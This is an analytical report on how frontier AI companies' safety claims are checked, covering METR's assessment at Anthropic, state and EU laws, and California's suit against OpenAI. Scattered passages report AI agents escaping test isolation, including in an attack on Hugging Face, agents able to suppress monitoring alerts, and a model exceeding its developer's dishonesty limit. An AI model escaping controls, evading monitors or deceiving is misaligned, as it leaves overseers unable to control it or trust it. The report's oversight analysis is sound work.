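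Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the target of the July attack. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Most of the public information about these agreements concerns access and publication, which are only part of a good evaluation.

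### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed result of inside access so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can check them.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's pledge. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, but it received free credit for using Claude and used most of it on data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that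 METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks that someone can define clearly and grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

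Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

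METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the different causes add up. METR's range then works out as follows:

| Pace compared with before | One year's progress, in months at the old pace | Pace if only AI's share of the increase counts |
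|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 16 | 1.24 times |
| 2 times | 24 | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 36 | 2.6 times |

The last column matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling of progress due to AI as one sign that a model can automate AI research. On this simple reading, METR's central estimate is just under a doubling, and its range extends well above and below that.

Scripps News reported the result in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower estimate concerns performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. The estimate also differs greatly from the impressions of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate in informal Slack polls was that the best internal model made them about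 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and employees can work much faster while the company still waits for long training runs.

### Public and private wording

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the effect of AI on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" a more informative description than "less than two".

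The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also left out its doubt about the number that mattered under its policy. Nobody could have discovered that omission by comparing public documents, which is how watchdogs found most of the recent cases against AI companies.

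In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the review alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). She did not present this as METR's official view.

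### What a reader can verify

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

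Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that could help competing developers speed up, a reason METR recorded without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive material. The concern about speeding up competitors is serious, because a company that worries about a race would make it worse by publishing a guide to faster research. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

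A reader can check who did the work, for how long and on what terms, and can follow the argument from the benchmark scores. This public evidence cannot establish the conclusion alone, because reasonable assumptions give anything from almost no acceleration (1.1) to nearly a tripling (2.9). METR reached its view partly from evidence it cannot show, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The claim is therefore at the level of checking, out of the five, where an independent body has examined it from inside but the public has to trust that body.

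METR's disclosures are valuable even where evidence is missing. For instance, METR revealed that it had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This doesn't show that the division was embarrassing, but without the disclosure the public would not have known that anyone had planned to look. Nobody could settle the same question about OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team.

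The redactions also conflict with an argument Cotra made six weeks earlier, again in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, instead of a verdict, so that competing companies can copy safety methods that work, independent scientists can join the discussion, and readers can judge the quality of the evaluators. She wrote of the Hugging Face report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of the November assessment can't interpret it as well as people who saw the unredacted version.

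Anthropic could improve on this without helping competitors by letting a second evaluator examine the same material and report whether it agrees with METR. It could also publish cryptographic hashes of the redacted evidence, as it did for unrepaired software flaws in April. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

### Is METR independent enough?

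A month before Anthropic announced its agreement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not. His reasons were that METR had close personal ties to the company, too few staff and partly connected funding, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

Gyges considers the objection about personal ties the most serious. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit. In a further example, a member of the team for the November assessment discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without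 the conflict. This is better than saying nothing, but less strict than accounting practice, where a person who discusses a job with the client is normally taken off the audit.

The evidence on funding is more favourable to METR. It takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND, the policy research organisation, to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits that this can't be proved. Even if the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is only about a seventh of it.

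The free tokens are a more direct benefit. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell and that those METR receives could be worth millions of dollars. METR uses tokens from several companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than one review. Donors could simply pay the normal price instead. Anthropic's own criteria say evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large supply of free tokens is in some tension with the second condition.

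METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is little more than half a year's work for one person. That was enough to study one question in depth, and a review, like a financial audit, doesn't have to check everything. But this one can't support a general assurance that Anthropic keeps its promises, and even the six staff with continuing access will have to leave most of the company unexamined.

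Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR seems to partly agree, since it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The October agreement addresses some of the concern by removing the veto, but an evaluator that is free to publish may still worry about losing future access.

METR's conduct is the best evidence that it does not mainly want to please its host. It called Anthropic's argument inadequate in May, and in November it criticised the public wording on acceleration and revealed both the redactions and the dropped check. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in March, May and November, though the risk may really have been low each time. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to release, Anthropic disagrees, and a lot of revenue depends on the decision.

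Another reply is that Gyges is criticising a role METR never claimed. METR has previously denied that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight, and it was Amodei who compared evaluators with bank supervisors. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks investigators should first produce better evidence. Her argument is persuasive for a claim such as "the risk is low", but less so for promises with a date, a number or a required safeguard, which an evaluator with inside access could check today.

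### Bank examiners, auditors and levels of assurance

The banking comparison is useful mainly because it shows what METR lacks. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the positions of American bank examiners and the auditors of listed companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiners | Financial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | A government agency, largely from charges on banks | The company they audit |
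| Why does the company let them in? | It agreed to | The law requires it | It needs an audit by law |
| Can the company remove them? | Apparently | No | Yes, but it has to disclose the change |
| What can they do about a problem? | Publish it, subject to redaction | Order changes and seek penalties | Refuse to approve the accounts |
| What does the public see? | Conclusions and the evidence left after redaction | Very little, because their findings are confidential | A short opinion, without the working papers |

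METR compares well in two rows of the table, because auditors take money from the companies they check and bank examiners tell the public almost nothing about individual banks. People trust auditors anyway because regulators inspect their work and investors can sue them, and they trust examiners because examiners can force a bank to act. METR has neither this accountability nor this power, so it needs to persuade people with published evidence. Heavy redaction therefore damages trust in METR more than confidentiality damages trust in a bank examiner.

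Several groups have proposed standards that would fill part of this gap. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has drawn up minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency. METR's November assessment does fairly well on all three, since METR controlled its conclusions, saw unusually sensitive data and disclosed the redactions. But readers could not check the main result, so such conditions can protect an evaluator's integrity without letting outsiders verify its findings.

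GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has focused on compliance. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere, describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways for an outsider to check whether a company followed its own framework. They differ in who does the review, what the reviewer may see and how much is published. Such a review is closer to what Amodei pledged than a risk assessment is. It would also be easier to verify, but a company with a weak framework could pass it while taking large risks.

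*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system, at the lowest level, to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, at the highest.

METR's November work examined the records it covered in unusual depth, but it seems closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. METR spent eleven weeks on it, relied on data that Anthropic chose to provide, and did not run the unreleased models. An evaluator working this way gets a good picture if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could withhold or alter the records that matter. The METR staff now inside Anthropic could reduce that risk by testing internal models themselves and choosing without notice which records to inspect. A fixed-term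 contract that Anthropic can't end early after a bad report would also help, and it would meet Gyges's strongest objection without a new law.

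## Laws, lawsuits and insiders

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. American AI companies aren't legally required to invite evaluators. A published safety promise is usually not a contract, so a reader who relied on it can't sue just because the company abandoned it.

A company's safety promise can become enforceable in several ways. A legislature can require companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Prosecutors can treat a false claim about safety as a deceptive business practice, and investors can sue over a false claim in a share filing. An official can also write the promise into a signed agreement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this in 2025 when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement requires OpenAI to have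 an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model.

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models' weights and how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that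 makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A company that used none can comply by saying so. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement from the final law, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who later obtains the full text can then check whether the explanation was honest.

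The law also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. During the bill's passage, legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company that wrongly rated a risk as "low" could therefore argue that this was a reasonable judgement, but it would have little defence if it falsely wrote "we ran this test before release".

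Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a public-safety authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, the model subverts its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report it under this law.

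Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For a company with billions in revenue, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

Most of the information California gets under SB 53 comes from the companies' own reports. The most useful may be the summaries of risk from internal use, because they can cover models the public has never heard of. Large developers normally send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, but the law gives the office no right to test a model or inspect a company's records. The public sees even less, because incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 (Kilpatrick, 2025). Members of the public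 may also report incidents (DLA Piper, 2025), so the state has at least one source the companies don't control.

### When vague wording pays

When companies have a duty to follow their own frameworks, they can benefit from promising little. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that fails more than 5% of a set of jailbreak tests, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that fail 8% of the tests. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate.

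xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. If SB 53 had been in force at the time, xAI could have faced a penalty because the limit was exact. OpenAI relied on ambiguity for its defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company's lawyers would conclude that vague commitments are legally safer than exact ones, and Anthropic's decision to write a separate, less detailed framework for the law is consistent with that.

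California's SB 53 limits the problem a little by requiring each framework to cover a fixed list of topics, which lets critics compare companies' frameworks. But the law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise on each topic. Legislators could require every threshold to come with a test, a score and a stated consequence. Companies could still choose lenient scores, but outsiders could see that they were lenient.

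### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California. It therefore shares California's weakness on outside evaluation, since a company only has to disclose how far evaluators were involved.

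New York's law differs from California's mainly in who enforces it. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, with power to write further rules. The office could use that power, within the limits of the law, to ask for more detail when companies send vague reports. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. New York will also give companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

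The European Union's AI Act goes much further. It places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold there, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the legal duties but must show compliance another way.

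Companies that signed the safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the external tests if it shows that its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough and finds none. The first exception could cover many of the small upgrades that companies now release every few weeks. The second should matter less as more evaluators set up, though a company may still find none if it offers poor terms.

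Before releasing a model, a signatory to the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on it, including the evaluators' reports or the reasons there are none. Signatories also commit to measurable risk tiers, which makes a vague framework harder to defend than in California. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had the power to enforce the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code.

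| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses any | Company discloses any | Required of signatories, with two exceptions |
| What the company reports | Framework, model reports, incidents, internal-use risk | Much the same | Framework, full model report, serious incidents |
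| What the authority can examine for itself | Nothing under this law, though the attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation | The new office's rules may add to what it sees | Documents, the model and its source code |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

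For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. The public sees little of what the AI Office sees, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to deal with the risks.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees signs of an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks (*Toward a Federal Framework*). There is much less agreement on whether anyone should check those frameworks.

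### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's earlier safety claims. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the title page does not cite. They allow California to challenge ordinary assurances about monitoring and test environments without showing that anyone faced a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

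OpenAI admits that the attack happened and that its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. California makes several further allegations, which no court has tested:

- OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it removed safeguards from the models and tested them in a flawed environment.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.
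- It did not follow its own internal policies.
- It obstructed the state's investigation, answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them. The figures may not be comparable, though, because many of the undisclosed incidents could be minor.

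California Attorney General Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Within seven weeks, the state had a number that outsiders could not have worked out from OpenAI's publications. But the alleged obstruction suggests that having the legal power to demand records doesn't guarantee getting them quickly. If the case proceeds, California can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath.

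California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks refunds, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They would be far higher if the court counted every misleading message or every customer who saw one, as California courts have sometimes done. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

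OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Those disclosures give California a reason to look at them too, but they do not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI did anything unlawful.

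### Other suits over safety claims

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California accuses OpenAI of exaggerating its safety, while the nonprofits largely agree with the companies' warnings about danger and cite them as evidence against the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property to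 sue under this law.

Other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman falsely assured users that the product was safe. Florida is relying on its law against deceptive practices, among others, and could seek up to $10,000 per violation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These cases mostly concern children, dangerous advice and mental health, so they will reveal little about weapons tests or safety frameworks, but they could help establish when a general claim that an AI product is safe becomes deceptive.

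Securities law has so far played a smaller part. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI, but neither penalty concerned safety. Anthropic's share filing could change this. If the company sells shares and its filing contains an important false statement, investors who lose money can sue without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Its claims about safety and governance therefore carry more legal risk in the filing than they would in a blog post.

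### Whistleblowers and the three dismissed researchers

Authorities and outside evaluators both depend on staff willing to tell them where to look. Departing OpenAI staff could once lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024 after the public learned of them. SB 53 now protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop them from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

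California's protection covers employees who report a problem to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate it. It does not extend to employees who tell journalists or a private evaluator such as METR.

This gap became important in October 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

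The researchers gave a different account, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He added that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

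Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policy. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 may not protect what he did, because METR is not on the list. Older employment laws might still protect him, depending on the facts.

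The dismissals could make inside evaluation less effective, whoever is right. An evaluator in an unfamiliar company relies on employees to mention odd results or missing files, and employees are less likely to do this if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. The researchers wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had weakened its culture of open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could reduce this problem by specifying in writing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, and by letting the evaluator ask for more without the employee having to decide whether to share it. California could add approved evaluators to its list of protected recipients.

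### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the government could check for itself.

The FRONTIER Act relies most on private checkers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July with four colleagues, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would have let the government suspend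 a model's development as well as its release, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so checkers would have no federal minimum to measure a company against.

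Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give the regulator leverage, because a company that wants to sell its model has a strong incentive to hand over whatever the regulator asks for. But approval before release comes too late to address dangers that arise during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would address this problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies. It comes closest to the bank examiners Dario Amodei used as his model, because the evaluators would have legal authority and the company could not remove them. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace several generations of models would come out before then.

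### Should checks be compulsory?

Voluntary checks leave out the companies that most need them. xAI did not take part in METR's exercise at four companies and faced no consequences. A company that volunteers can choose its evaluator, limit the scope and end the arrangement. If California's account is accurate, its investigators learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public. Compulsory checks would also be fairer to careful companies, since their rivals would bear the same burden.

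A common objection is that governments lack the people to do this well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a compulsory check before release binds companies only as far as CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the capacity to carry it out. It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each lab released a model every six weeks, there would be about 43 releases a year. Three teams could keep up if each check took three weeks. If each took eleven weeks, as METR's study of a single question at Anthropic did, the government would need about ten teams. That is a manageable number of people, though they would have to be specialists whom the labs also want to hire.

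Supporters of private checkers reply that official rules go out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition might improve their methods, but if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the lenient ones may win the most business. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers and collecting the fees itself.

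The political objection, that an administration could block releases to punish a critic or favour a friend, is harder to answer. The restrictions of June 2026 showed how little an administration might tell the public. This is a strong argument against an unlimited power to approve models, but a weaker one against requiring companies to show records to inspectors. Congress could grant the inspection power first, and let the government stop a release only under published criteria, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

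Compulsory checks and lawsuits could also discourage companies from being candid. Boone reports that California's case against OpenAI cites the company's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may decide to publish less, or to avoid tests whose results could later be used in court. Legislators could counter this by making such disclosures compulsory for all companies and reducing penalties for those that report a problem promptly, so that companies would have more to lose by hiding a problem than by reporting it.
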